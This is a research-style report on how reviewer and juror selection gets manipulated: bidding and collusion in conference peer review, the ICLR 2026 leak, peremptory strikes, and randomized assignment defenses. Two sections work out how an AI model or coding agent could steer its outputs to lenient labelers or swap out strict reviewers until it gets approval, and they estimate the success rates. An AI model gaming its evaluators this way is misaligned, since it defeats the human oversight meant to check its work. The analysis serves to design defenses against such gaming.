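where b is 0.25 for an eager bid, 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger, so an eager bid lifts a text score of 0.4 to 0.80. That reviewer now ranks above someone with a text score of 0.79 who made no bid.

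The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σ x_pr S_pr

Here x_pr is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 otherwise. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers. If a reviewer has declared a conflict of interest with a paper, x_pr must be 0.

Suppose three reviewers each take one of three papers, and the text scores are as follows.

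| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If nobody bids, the best assignment gives Paper 1 to Ana, Paper 2 to Ben and Paper 3 to Carla, for a total score of 2.0. But a friend of Carla's wrote Paper 1. Carla doesn't declare the conflict, and she enters an eager bid for the paper, which raises her score for it from 0.4 to 0.8. Giving her Paper 1 and Ana Paper 3 now totals 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so the software swaps them, and Paper 1 goes from the most suitable reviewer to the least suitable.

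The false bid worked because Ana hadn't bid. If she had marked Paper 1 as "willing", her score for it would have been 0.87, and the original assignment would have scored higher, 2.17 to 2.10. Xing and Brian (2026) point out in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that many submissions get very few positive bids, so a false one can have a large effect. Carla could also have got Paper 1 without bidding for it, by marking Paper 3 as "not willing" and leaving the rest blank. Her score for Paper 3 would then have dropped to almost zero, and the best remaining assignment would have given her Paper 1.

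Bids have a large effect at real conferences too. According to figures quoted in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon et al., 2022), 77.4% of assignments at AAAI 2021 went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. A rough estimate from the same conference was that 79.3% of those assignments might not have happened without the bid. Together, these figures suggest that about 61% of all assignments depended on a positive bid. AAAI 2026 adopted stronger safeguards, but more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who made a positive bid still received only papers they had bid on.

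Most of the influence that bids have on reviewer assignment is useful. Reviewers often know their own expertise better than a text model can estimate it, and a conference gains little by assigning people papers that bore them. But bidding takes little effort, and nothing in the process tests whether a reviewer's interest is real.

### Collusion rings

In a collusion ring, authors who also serve as reviewers arrange to review each other's papers and recommend them. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes one at an AI conference. The members told each other the titles of their submissions, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote what. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those who were assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews, and some may also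 have lobbied area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper's evaluation. Occasionally, members sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

Littman did not name the conference or publish the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many papers the ring affected. Most other accounts give as little detail. The computing societies ACM and IEEE set up a joint committee to investigate allegations about reviewing at ISCA 2019, a computer-architecture conference, according to ACM (2021). In an August 2026 letter, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received evidence of people trying to coordinate bids outside the conference's system, but it gave no numbers.

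Some authors have tried to manipulate reviewer assignment without a partner by creating a false identity and getting it assigned to their own papers. Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025) reports the discovery of 94 fake reviewer profiles. That is few compared with the thousands of genuine reviewers, but nobody knows how many other fake profiles exist.

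Organisers can rarely be sure who bid dishonestly, so Jecmen and colleagues ran a mock conference in a graduate course, with 28 invented paper titles. The students first bid honestly, then bid to be assigned their partners' papers, having been warned that organisers would look for suspicious bids. Of the 31 students who completed the second round, 11 bid mainly for their partners' papers and stayed mostly neutral on others in their field. Another nine marked most of the other papers in their field as unwanted. Four arranged their bids in a cycle, with each member bidding for one other member's paper. The students came up with several strategies without training, but they had nothing at stake, so real colluders may behave differently.

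Some conferences responded by abandoning bidding. ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference, did so in 2021, and its program chairs made every assignment. SIGARCH and TCCA's *Best Practices for Conference Reviewing* (2021), guidance from two computer-architecture groups, says conferences must not use bids to assign reviewers to individual papers. The computer-vision conference CVPR also dropped bidding.

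AAAI kept bids but restricted reciprocal assignments, in which two authors review each other's papers. Cui and colleagues calculated that the previous year's method would have created 950 such pairs from mutual bids in the first phase of AAAI 2026. Their new method created none and kept 97.2% of the maximum total similarity. Some of those bids were probably innocent, because two specialists in a narrow field may want to read each other's work.

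For its 2027 conference, AAAI has banned reciprocal assignments based on mutual bids in the main matching runs. It heavily penalizes those that arise without mutual bids but does not ban them, because small fields may make a few unavoidable. It will audit the reviews from any that remain. Authors who arrange reciprocal reviews to inflate scores risk having their papers rejected and being banned for several years.

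### Manipulating the text match

Conferences that replaced bids with text matching assumed that the text scores were safe. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah tested this assumption in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024), using 3,218 accepted papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023 and no bids. They picked pairs in which the reviewer ranked 101st by similarity to the paper. OpenReview, which many of these conferences use, sets scores below the top 100 to zero, so such a reviewer would normally be very unlikely to get the paper.

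The researchers then acted as an author and a reviewer working together, and the reviewer rose to the top five about 92% of the time. That figure comes from only 25 trials, in which a person checked that the altered abstracts still made sense. However, the rate was 93% in 300 automated trials. The author and reviewer didn't need to work in similar fields. Of 100 reviewers who started in 1,001st place, 67 reached the top five.

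Both the author and the reviewer could manipulate the assignment. The author writes the abstract, and the reviewer can choose which past papers count as evidence of expertise. The reviewer's choice of papers was enough to reach the top five in 41% of trials, with no change to the abstract. Conferences have a good reason to allow this choice, because old papers may not reflect what someone works on now.

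The study measured reviewer rankings without applying the workload limits and conflict rules that could keep a highly ranked reviewer from getting the paper. It also considered only one colluder on a panel of three to six. But the manipulation would be hard to prove. When 58 researchers wrote short reviews of papers with either manipulated or harmlessly paraphrased abstracts, none suspected manipulation, though nobody had asked them to look for it. They called 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrased ones. An author whose abstract drew this complaint could plausibly blame careless writing.

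Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah informed the platform before publishing *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, and the platform introduced safeguards that a major AI conference has since used. They recommend requiring reviewers to list more of their papers, which gives a colluder less control over the profile. They found that when reviewers had to keep ten papers, only 19% reached the top five. Averaging over past papers also helps. In tests where reviewers could not edit their profiles, 32% reached the top five under averaging, compared with 49% when only the closest paper counted. However, using the closest paper tends to give better matches for honest reviewers. The researchers also suggest adding some randomness to the assignment.

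OpenReview's *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* still describes a setting that lets people exclude publications from their profiles. It recommends a newer text model that includes SPECTER's second version. Hsieh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in that version in preliminary tests.

### From a false bid to a better score

Getting the right reviewer helps an author only if the review changes the paper's score. Nobody can rerun a real conference with the same papers and honest reviewers to measure this, so *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated one. It gave AI agents the profiles of 140 real researchers and had them bid on and review 100 synthetic papers, with three reviews per paper. In one version, all the agents were honest. In others, about 18 or 47 of the 92 agents who were also authors belonged to collusion rings of two or three. Members targeted only papers in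 their own areas of expertise, which made their bids look plausible.

In simulations with honest bidding, 28–30% of the target papers had at least one reviewer from the author's collusion ring, because ring members worked on similar subjects. Collusive bidding raised this to 72–77%. Colluders then scored the papers about 2 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the honest reviewers of the same papers did. Papers assigned to a ring member averaged 0.84 to 0.89 points higher than in the matching honest simulation.

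The conference as a whole changed much less. The average review score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with the smaller number of colluders and to 4.72 with the larger. Of the 30 papers that a separate AI grader judged best, 22 or 23 were among the 30 with the highest review scores, about as many as before.

The rise in access to target papers may be larger than it would be at a real conference. In this simulation, the matching score was the text score plus twice the bid, and bids ran from −1 to 2 unless the reviewer refused the paper outright. Raising a bid by one level therefore added 2 points, while the text score could add at most 1, so text mattered mainly between reviewers who had made the same bid. AAAI's 2026 formula gives expertise more weight. The researchers also instructed the agents to collude, so the 2-point difference shows how language models follow that instruction rather than how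 far human colluders would dare to go.

### Deals between strangers

Littman's account and the simulations assume that ring members cooperate. Xing and Brian instead study people who have just met. They found public social media posts in which reviewers look for "bidding teammates" at a named conference, offering to bid on a stranger's paper and score it highly in return for the same favor. Conflict-of-interest rules don't cover these people because they have never worked together.

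In theory, such deals should collapse. Suppose an author gains 10 points from a favorable review, and a reviewer loses 3 points, in effort and risk of punishment, by writing a dishonest one. If both partners keep the deal, each gains 7. But neither partner's review affects whether the other keeps the deal, so each does 3 points better by reviewing honestly, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making acceptance more valuable doesn't resolve it, because the 10 points depend entirely on the partner. Anyone who foresees this has no reason to bid, reveal a paper's title or answer the post.

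Xing and Brian argue that repetition keeps the deals alive. Major conferences have deadlines every few months, authors always see the reviews of their own papers, and the online groups remember who broke a promise. Cooperation can then last if

δ ≥ (dπ + c)/b + k/(ρb)

where δ is how much a person values the next round, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. A dishonest review brings a punishment π with probability d and takes extra effort c, and receiving one is worth b. Using up a bid costs k, and the bid leads to the assignment with probability ρ. In the example, if bidding costs nothing, the condition is δ ≥ 3/10.

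By this formula, AI writing tools make collusion easier to sustain because they reduce the effort of writing a convincing review. In the paper's simulation, reducing that effort from an assumed 40% of the value of a favorable review to an assumed 8% raised the share of people who could sustain a deal from 68.2% to 91.9%.

In a larger simulation, with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in groups of four, because members of larger groups competed for the same places on panels. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most elaborate strategy, they displaced 70 accepted papers by honest researchers. The displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the borderline, so the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, and almost all the harm fell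 on the researchers whose papers were displaced.

The same simulation gives reason to doubt that AAAI's ban on reciprocal assignments will stop much collusion. A similar ban reduced the success rate of two-person deals only from 31.2% to 25.7%. The ban applies only when both partners would be assigned each other's papers at the same conference, so one partner can return the favor at a later deadline. Three people can also avoid the ban if the first reviews the second's paper, the second reviews the third's, and the third reviews the first's.

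No conference publishes the bidding data needed to check these results. Xing and Brian matched the simulation to public figures such as the number of papers and reviews, but had to assume the value of an acceptance, the size of the punishment and the share of respondents who are genuine. They also assumed that everyone acts in their own best interest, but real colluders may be clumsier. The posts show that people look for such deals, but not how many they complete.

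### The leak at ICLR 2026

People can influence a review without manipulating the assignment if they can find out who the reviewers are. On November 27, 2025, the organisers of ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. By then, according to ICLR, someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's total, and was circulating them. By the next morning, a commenter had publicly posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* says the bug exposed identities at many other conferences too.

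Reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers followed, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers also heard that people might have been exploiting the bug since November 11, so any score that changed during the author-reviewer discussion could have changed under pressure.

The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable. Instead, they froze the discussion and restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began. They also gave each paper a new area chair, so that the leaked names no longer showed whom to pressure. Restoring the scores removed the effects of bribes and threats, but it also removed every change that reviewers had made honestly. The new area chairs had to read the discussion and judge how it would have ended.

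The organisers banned members of the ICLR community who had tried to collude or had harassed others, and rejected their papers. In a March 2026 retrospective, ICLR reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. This similarity is weak evidence about individual papers, because in Xing and Brian's simulation dozens of decisions changed with almost no effect on the overall figures.

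### What carries over to AI systems

Carla and the authors in the text-matching study changed the input to the matching software, not the software itself. The same approach could work on any selector whose input the judged party can shape. An abstract helps determine who reviews a paper as well as what the reviewer thinks of it. A chatbot's answers would likewise affect both who rates them and how they are rated if a company used the answers' wording to assign them to labelers. If some wordings tended to reach lenient labelers, training on those labelers' ratings would reinforce those wordings, even if the model had no information about the labelers. None of the conference studies tested this.

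A company can reduce the risk by assigning evaluators based on information the model does not produce, for example by matching labelers to the user's question instead of the model's answer. This is harder with coding agents, because the files an agent chooses to change can determine who has to approve its work.

Reciprocity applies less to AI systems that select their evaluators. Conference reviewers can trade favorable reviews because they are also authors, but a labeler usually has no work for the chatbot to judge. An AI system also doesn't need a partner who keeps promises, because it can steer its work to someone who is sincerely lenient. That person has agreed to nothing and done nothing wrong, so threatening evaluators with bans or giving colluders reasons to distrust each other would not prevent the steering.

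A model in training could learn to manipulate the selector faster than an author could. An author can submit to a given conference only once a year and sees the result for a handful of papers. A model may receive ratings on many thousands of answers, enough to pick up a much weaker link between wording and approval. But a company that trains a model can record every input to the assignment and rerun it with different inputs, while conference organisers depend on bids and profiles from thousands of volunteers.

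## Striking evaluators from a panel: evidence from jury selection

In most American courts, the two sides in a trial openly help choose the jurors, whereas conference authors who influence the choice of their reviewers usually have to hide it. The court summons a pool of residents, and the judge and lawyers question them. The judge removes anyone who seems unable to be impartial, which is called removal for cause. Each side may then strike a limited number of the remaining candidates without giving a reason. Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, report that the median state allows each side six strikes in trials for serious crimes that do not carry the death penalty.

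Courts use two main procedures for striking jurors. In one, the lawyers question all the candidates before anyone uses a strike. In the other, they see candidates in small groups or one at a time, and must decide whether to strike each one before they know who comes next.

### Opposed and one-sided strikes

Suppose a trial has a single juror, and candidates' chances of voting to convict are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the juror is chosen at random, the average chance of conviction is 0.5 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Now suppose the court brings in three candidates, both sides can tell how likely each one is to convict, and each side has one strike. The defense strikes the candidate most likely to convict and the prosecution strikes the one least likely to, which leaves the median candidate. The average chance of conviction is still 0.5, but the variance falls to 0.05.

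If the defense gets both strikes, it keeps the candidate least likely to convict. That candidate's chance of convicting averages 25%, half the average under random choice. Under random choice, 10% of jurors selected have less than a 10% chance of convicting. This share falls to 2.8% if each side gets one strike and rises to 27.1% if the defense gets both.

Equal numbers of strikes cancel out only if both sides can predict jurors equally well. If the prosecution can predict how the three candidates would vote and the defense has to strike at random, the average chance of conviction rises to 0.625. Revesz argues in *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge* that something similar happens in real trials. Liberal jurors are easier to identify from their demographics than conservative ones, so strikes probably make juries more conservative even when both sides have the same number.

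The law sometimes deliberately gives the two sides unequal numbers of strikes. In federal trials for serious crimes, the defense usually gets ten and the prosecution six. If both sides knew exactly how likely each of 28 candidates was to convict, the twelve jurors left would have an average conviction chance of 0.43. *Peremptory Challenges* (Leak, 2021) reports that many states have moved towards equal numbers in recent decades. *Asymmetry as Fairness* (Roberts, 2015) defends the older, unequal arrangement, arguing that the case for abolishing strikes does not apply equally to the two sides.

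### Seeing candidates one at a time

When lawyers do not know who the next candidate will be, they have to decide whether the current one is bad enough to be worth a strike. *Optimal Jury Selection* (Brams and Davis, 1978) models this decision as a game and solves it by working backwards from the last seat. Each side's best choice depends on the candidate, the spread of opinion in the population, the number of seats still to fill and the number of strikes each side has left.

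In the one-juror example, if both sides have used their strikes, the third candidate serves and convicts half the time on average. If only the defense still has a strike when the second candidate appears, it should strike anyone whose chance of convicting is above 0.5, which lowers the average to 0.375. If only the prosecution has one left, the average is 0.625. Striking the first candidate would leave the defense with the only strike, so the prosecution should do it only if that candidate is below 0.375. By the same reasoning, the defense should strike the first candidate only above 0.625, and anyone in between serves.

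The juror's chance of convicting still averages 0.5, but its variance rises from 0.05 to 0.064, and the probability of seating a juror with less than a 10% chance of convicting rises from 2.8% to 7.5%. An extreme candidate can now be seated when the side that objects has already used its strike.

Moro and Van der Linden found a larger difference when they simulated juries of twelve with six strikes per side. They called a juror extreme if at least 90% of the population was more likely to convict. Random selection put at least one such juror on more than 70% of juries. That share fell to 27–29% when lawyers saw candidates one at a time, and to below 1% when they saw all of them before striking any.

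The same precision can exclude a minority. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up the tenth of the population least likely to convict. In the one-juror example, a member of the minority gets the seat 10% of the time under random choice, 7.5% when candidates appear one at a time and 2.8% when they appear together. This can happen even if neither side cares about ethnicity, because when only one of the three candidates belongs to the minority, the prosecution strikes that candidate as the least likely to convict.

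In the larger simulations, the choice of procedure mattered for minority representation only when the groups were highly polarized. With a 10% minority and extreme polarization, 17.1% of juries had at least one minority member when lawyers saw candidates one at a time, compared with 2.3% when they saw all the candidates before striking any. With mild polarization, the figures were 66.5% and 64.5%, close to the 71.9% expected from random selection. Giving both sides more strikes excluded more of the extreme jurors under either procedure but also left fewer minority jurors.

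Strikes can even make extreme jurors more common than random selection would. Moro and Van der Linden give an example with one juror and one strike per side, in which three-quarters of the population almost never convicts and the rest almost always does. The prosecution is likely to use its strike on the first candidate, leaving only the defense able to strike later candidates.

### When moderate jurors make a lopsided jury

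Removing extreme individuals doesn't prevent extreme juries. *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection* (Flanagan, 2015) proves that the two most common American procedures make it more likely that every juror comes from the same end of the range of opinion, and that no strike procedure can be relied on to make such juries less likely.

Suppose a court chooses three jurors from five candidates, and each side sees all five and strikes one. A random jury of three has a 12.5% chance of falling entirely below the population's median inclination to convict. With strikes, this happens whenever at least four of the five candidates are below the median, because the defense strikes any candidate above it and the prosecution can remove only one of those below. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or 18.75%. For twelve jurors and six strikes per side, a formula from Moro and Van der Linden gives 1.1%, compared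 with 0.02% for a random jury. Striking equal numbers from both ends also gives a group with a small share of the pool an even smaller share of the jury.

Strikes can change the chance of conviction even when both sides get the same number. If all three jurors must vote to convict, and they vote independently, a random jury convicts 12.5% of the time. With one strike per side, this rises to 14.3%, although the average juror is no more likely to convict than before. The remaining jurors tend to be more alike, so all three are more likely to favor conviction. Flanagan showed more generally that equal strikes help the prosecution when conviction must be unanimous and opinion in the population is symmetric. One-sided strikes have a much larger effect. In the same example, the chance of conviction rises to 31.3% if the prosecution gets both strikes and falls to 4.5% if the defense gets both.

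### Evidence from real trials

The models assume that lawyers can predict how jurors will vote, which is hard to test because nobody sees how the excluded people would have voted. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) describes an early attempt by Zeisel and Diamond, who worked with a federal court in Illinois on 12 criminal trials. They formed mock juries from people whom the lawyers had struck or the court had not used, and concluded that strikes appeared to have changed the verdict in at least one case.

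*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) uses chance differences between jury pools in more than 700 felony trials held in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The people available for a trial varied from day to day, so some defendants happened to face a pool with no Black members. Comparing defendants by their jury pool is fairer than comparing them by their final jury, because lawyers have already influenced the final jury's racial makeup with their strikes.

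| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Adjusted for other differences, the gap in the first row was 16 percentage points. It disappeared in the second row because juries convicted fewer Black defendants and more white ones.

The effect is surprisingly large, because pools had about 27 people and juries had six, so a lone Black member of the pool would get a seat only 22% of the time under random choice. Some pools had several Black members, but many of the affected juries must still have had none. The pool may have influenced these juries because a prosecutor who strikes a Black candidate has fewer strikes left for other people who might acquit, or because the questioning went differently with that person in the room. The study can't show which explanation is right, because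 it measures the effect of the pool and not of individual strikes. Its results also come from two counties with few Black residents, and dividing the trials by the defendant's race and the pool's racial makeup leaves much smaller groups to compare.

Jurors' age matters as well as their race. *Down to the Last Strike* describes another study in which randomly assigned older jury pools led to many more convictions than younger ones. Prosecutors tended to strike younger candidates and defense lawyers older ones, so both sides seemed to know how age would influence the verdict.

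It is less clear whether strikes change verdicts. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that the two sides' strikes were related to race but cancelled out, leaving the overall racial makeup of juries unchanged. Jury size substantially affected minority representation. *Race, Gender, and Juries* (Flanagan, 2018) found that in North Carolina, each prosecution strike was associated with a conviction rate 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This correlation may not be causal, because prosecutors may use more strikes in cases that differ in other ways. The two findings are compatible, since strikes could change a jury's opinions without changing its racial makeup.

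### Batson and the problem of stated reasons

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. Later rulings extended the ban to defense lawyers and to strikes based on sex. A side that objects to a strike must first show evidence that suggests discrimination. The other side must then give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the strike was deliberate discrimination.

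The second step is easy to pass. Halper and Kashner, quoting Justice Breyer, explain that the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible. Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022) mentions lawyers who objected to a candidate's shoes, or struck one person for being too quiet and another for being too loud. The judge then has to determine the lawyer's real motive, which even the lawyer may not know.

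Breyer wrote in 2005 about a case in which prosecutors had struck ten of eleven eligible Black candidates. The case had taken 17 years and eight proceedings, and of the 23 judges involved, six had found a violation and 16 had not. The defendant eventually won, but few others did. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that only seven Batson claims, or 4.4%, had succeeded on appeal in Arizona. It also cites a study of death-penalty trials in North Carolina, in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black candidates and 25.7% of the others. These rates don't prove that race was the reason for any particular strike, but they show a pattern that is hard to see when a court considers one strike at a time.

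Some states have tried to make the test stricter. Washington adopted a rule that does not require proof of deliberate discrimination and treats certain common excuses for strikes as presumptively invalid. Its appeal courts rejected only one strike between 1995 and 2017, but at least eight after the change. *The End of Batson?* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) reports that California, Connecticut and New Jersey have also overhauled their rules.

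### Abolition and its effects

England and Wales abolished strikes with a 1988 law, and Canada followed in 2019. Arizona became the first US state to abolish them, starting with trials whose jury selection began after January 1, 2022. Lawyers there can still ask a judge to remove someone for cause. Arizona's new rules give lawyers more time for questioning, encourage written questionnaires, and advise judges not to coax doubtful jurors into saying they can be fair.

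McMurdie and colleagues compared trials in Maricopa County, Arizona's most populous, in 2019 and 2022, before and after the state abolished peremptory strikes. McMurdie is one of the two judges who had petitioned for the change. The number of Hispanic jurors rose by 15% in criminal trials but fell by 4% in civil ones. Critics had expected more deadlocked juries, but the share of criminal trials ending that way was 6.6% before (27 of 409) and 6.7% after (13 of 195). The conviction rate fell slightly, from 81.9% of charges to 79.0%. Courts needed 3.1 candidates for each juror seated, down from 4.3.

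Conviction rates for particular groups can change a lot even when the overall rate stays nearly steady. Halper and Kashner compared Hispanic and other defendants in Maricopa County, using New Mexico, which kept strikes, to account for regional trends. Juries in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than others before strikes ended, and about 6 points less likely afterwards. The main estimate of the shift is 13.3 points, with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 23 points.

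This result is provisional. Halper and Kashner had no information about the jurors and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their surnames. The gap also reversed after abolition, whereas simply removing a bias should have closed it, although the imprecision of the estimate may explain the reversal. They found no significant change in judge-only trials, which involve no strikes, but that comparison had a standard error of 22 points, so it could have missed a change as large as the one in jury trials.

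Abolition also came with other reforms. Gordon (2024), in *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, emphasizes the changes to juror questioning, which were meant to serve some of the purposes that strikes had served. Arizona also raised jurors' pay late in 2022, and the pandemic may have changed who turned up. For *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 participants in the state's legal system. Judges largely supported the ban because they thought it made selection more efficient, but trial lawyers regretted losing control over who sat on the jury.

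### AI systems that can replace reviewers

An AI system that can decline a reviewer and ask for another has one-sided strikes, as does a developer who refreshes GitLab's list of recommended reviewers until a suitable name appears. The system may never have to reject anyone openly, because it can get the same result by waiting until a strict reviewer is unavailable or by withdrawing and resending a request.

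In the flawed-item example, 30% of the pool would approve the item. An agent that could recognize lenient reviewers perfectly and replace its reviewer up to twice would get a lenient one 66% of the time, or 47% of the time with the example's weak predictor. With perfect recognition and up to ten replacements, it would get one 98% of the time. A cap on replacements therefore helps, but even two are enough to change many verdicts.

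Hiding the next candidate is a weaker safeguard here than in a courtroom, because nobody is striking the lenient reviewers. Suppose reviewers' chances of approving are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can replace its reviewer twice. If it sees all three candidates at once, it can get an average approval chance of 0.75. If it sees them one at a time, it can still get 0.70 by accepting the first reviewer only if their chance of approving is above 0.625, and the second only if it is above 0.5.

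A company could create an opposing side by giving strikes to people who would suffer from a bad approval, such as the team that keeps the software running. That team would need to predict reviewers about as well as the agent does. Otherwise, an agent that has seen thousands of verdicts would have the same advantage as a prosecutor facing a defense that strikes at random. Even perfectly balanced strikes would be a poor solution for labelers who are supposed to represent the public, because the strikes would remove people with unusual views at both ends of the range of opinion.

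Asking the agent to explain each replacement would probably have the same weakness as Batson, since a language model can easily write a plausible reason. Arizona's approach is more promising. The agent could report that a reviewer is on leave or has never used the programming language, and someone with no stake in the verdict could check this before approving a replacement. Reviewers need expertise that jurors do not, so banning all replacements would sometimes leave the work with someone who can't judge it.

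Other differences from a courtroom make strikes harder to justify for an AI system. Defendants have strikes partly as protection against a government that could imprison them, and an agent waiting for approval of a patch has no comparable claim. Lawyers also know little about the new group of potential jurors at each trial, while an agent may have the same reviewers every week. In most American criminal trials, one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction, but many software projects require only one approval, so an agent may need to find only one lenient reviewer.

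## Random assignment and independent appointment

A conference can let reviewers bid on papers and still make false bids less useful by assigning papers partly at random. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, developed a way to do this while losing as little reviewer expertise as possible. Their method makes it harder for reviewers to get a particular paper in order to help a friend or hurt a rival. It offers much less protection if the selector itself favors a verdict, so someone else then has to appoint some of the reviewers.

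### Capping the chance of any match

Standard matching software decides outright whether reviewer r gets paper p. Jecmen and colleagues instead let x_pr be the probability of that match and cap it at a limit q:

maximise Σ x_pr S_pr

subject to

- 0 ≤ x_pr ≤ q for every paper and reviewer
- Σ_r x_pr = ℓ for every paper
- Σ_p x_pr ≤ k for every reviewer

S_pr is the similarity score, ℓ is the number of reviewers each paper needs, and k is the most papers one reviewer can take. Organisers can also set a lower cap for a pair they distrust, such as a reviewer and an author who used to work together.

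In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Carla, an eager bid guaranteed Carla her friend's paper. With a 50% cap, the same bid gets her the paper half the time. If she bids honestly, she never gets it. The cap also makes the assignment worse when everyone bids honestly, because Ana, the best reviewer for that paper, now gets it only half the time. In that case, the best total similarity falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

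Solving the program gives a table of probabilities, which the software then turns into an actual assignment. It finds a loop of undecided pairs that runs from a reviewer to a paper, on to another reviewer, and eventually back to the start. Going round the loop, it alternately raises and lowers the probabilities until at least one pair becomes certain or impossible. The shift can go in either direction, so the software picks one at random. If the largest possible shift is a in one direction and b in the other, it picks the first with probability b/(a + b), which keeps every pair's overall chance at the value from the table. It repeats this until no pairs are undecided. In Carla's case, one loop can cover all the undecided pairs, so a single coin flip decides the assignment.

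Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity, and the computation took 41 seconds. They then simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under standard matching, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without bidding but always got it with a dishonest bid. The reviewer with the hundredth-best match got it more than a quarter of the time by bidding dishonestly. The cap limited any dishonest reviewer's chance of getting the paper to one half.

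A dishonest reviewer can still reach the cap easily. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*, point out that the best strategy is still to bid for the target and against everything else. They compare the cap with several other defences. One replaces people's bids with predictions from a statistical model. This makes manipulation harder, but more than half of the honest reviewers in their test got the same papers whether they bid or not, so they would have little reason to bid. Another defence shows each reviewer only a random half of the papers and rules out the rest. This also limits a dishonest reviewer to a 50% chance, but the paper proves that a cap gives at least as much expected similarity. Showing only half the papers does save reviewers from bidding on papers that the random draw would later take away.

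Two dishonest reviewers on a panel of three are more dangerous than one because they can outvote the honest member. Limiting the chance that arbitrary pairs of reviewers are assigned to the same paper is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The problem becomes easy if organisers divide the reviewers into groups, such as universities, and allow at most one person from each group on a paper. In the ICLR test, with random groups of 15, this rule did not reduce similarity any further than the cap already had.

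### Spreading the chances further

A cap on assignment probabilities can leave some randomness unused. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three reviewers are equally good matches for three papers and each reviewer takes one. Giving every reviewer a one-third chance of every paper would not reduce similarity. But under a 50% cap, an assignment that gives two reviewers a 50% chance of each paper and the third no chance scores just as well, and standard solvers tend to return that answer.

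Their method, perturbed maximisation, replaces x_pr in the objective with a function whose growth slows as the probability rises, such as x − βx². With β = 0.1 and a similarity of 1, a paper split evenly between two reviewers scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.95. A paper split evenly among three scores 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.967, so the program now selects the wider split. On the ICLR 2018 data, the new method spread the probabilities more widely than a plain cap did at the same total similarity, though the highest probability for any one pair rose by about 2 percentage points.

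Neither method directly addresses reciprocal reviewing or former co-authors on the same panel. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents RAMP, which penalizes both. If two reviewers have bid on each other's papers, RAMP subtracts a multiple of (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are their chances of getting those papers. The square contains the term 2x₁x₂, so the penalty is largest when both matches are likely. RAMP also rewards panels whose members come from different regions. In the sampling step, it tries to put former co-authors next to each other in a loop, so that raising one's chance lowers the other's and they seldom end up on the same paper.

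On a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, RAMP took about 18 minutes and kept 97.4% of the best possible similarity. An exact method with similar aims took almost five hours.

| Method | Co-authors on the same paper | Reciprocal reviews after mutual bids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matching | 163 | 86 |
| Capped probabilities | 172 | 86 |
| Perturbed maximisation | 150 | 117 |
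| RAMP | 21 | 1 |
| Exact method | 0 | 0 |

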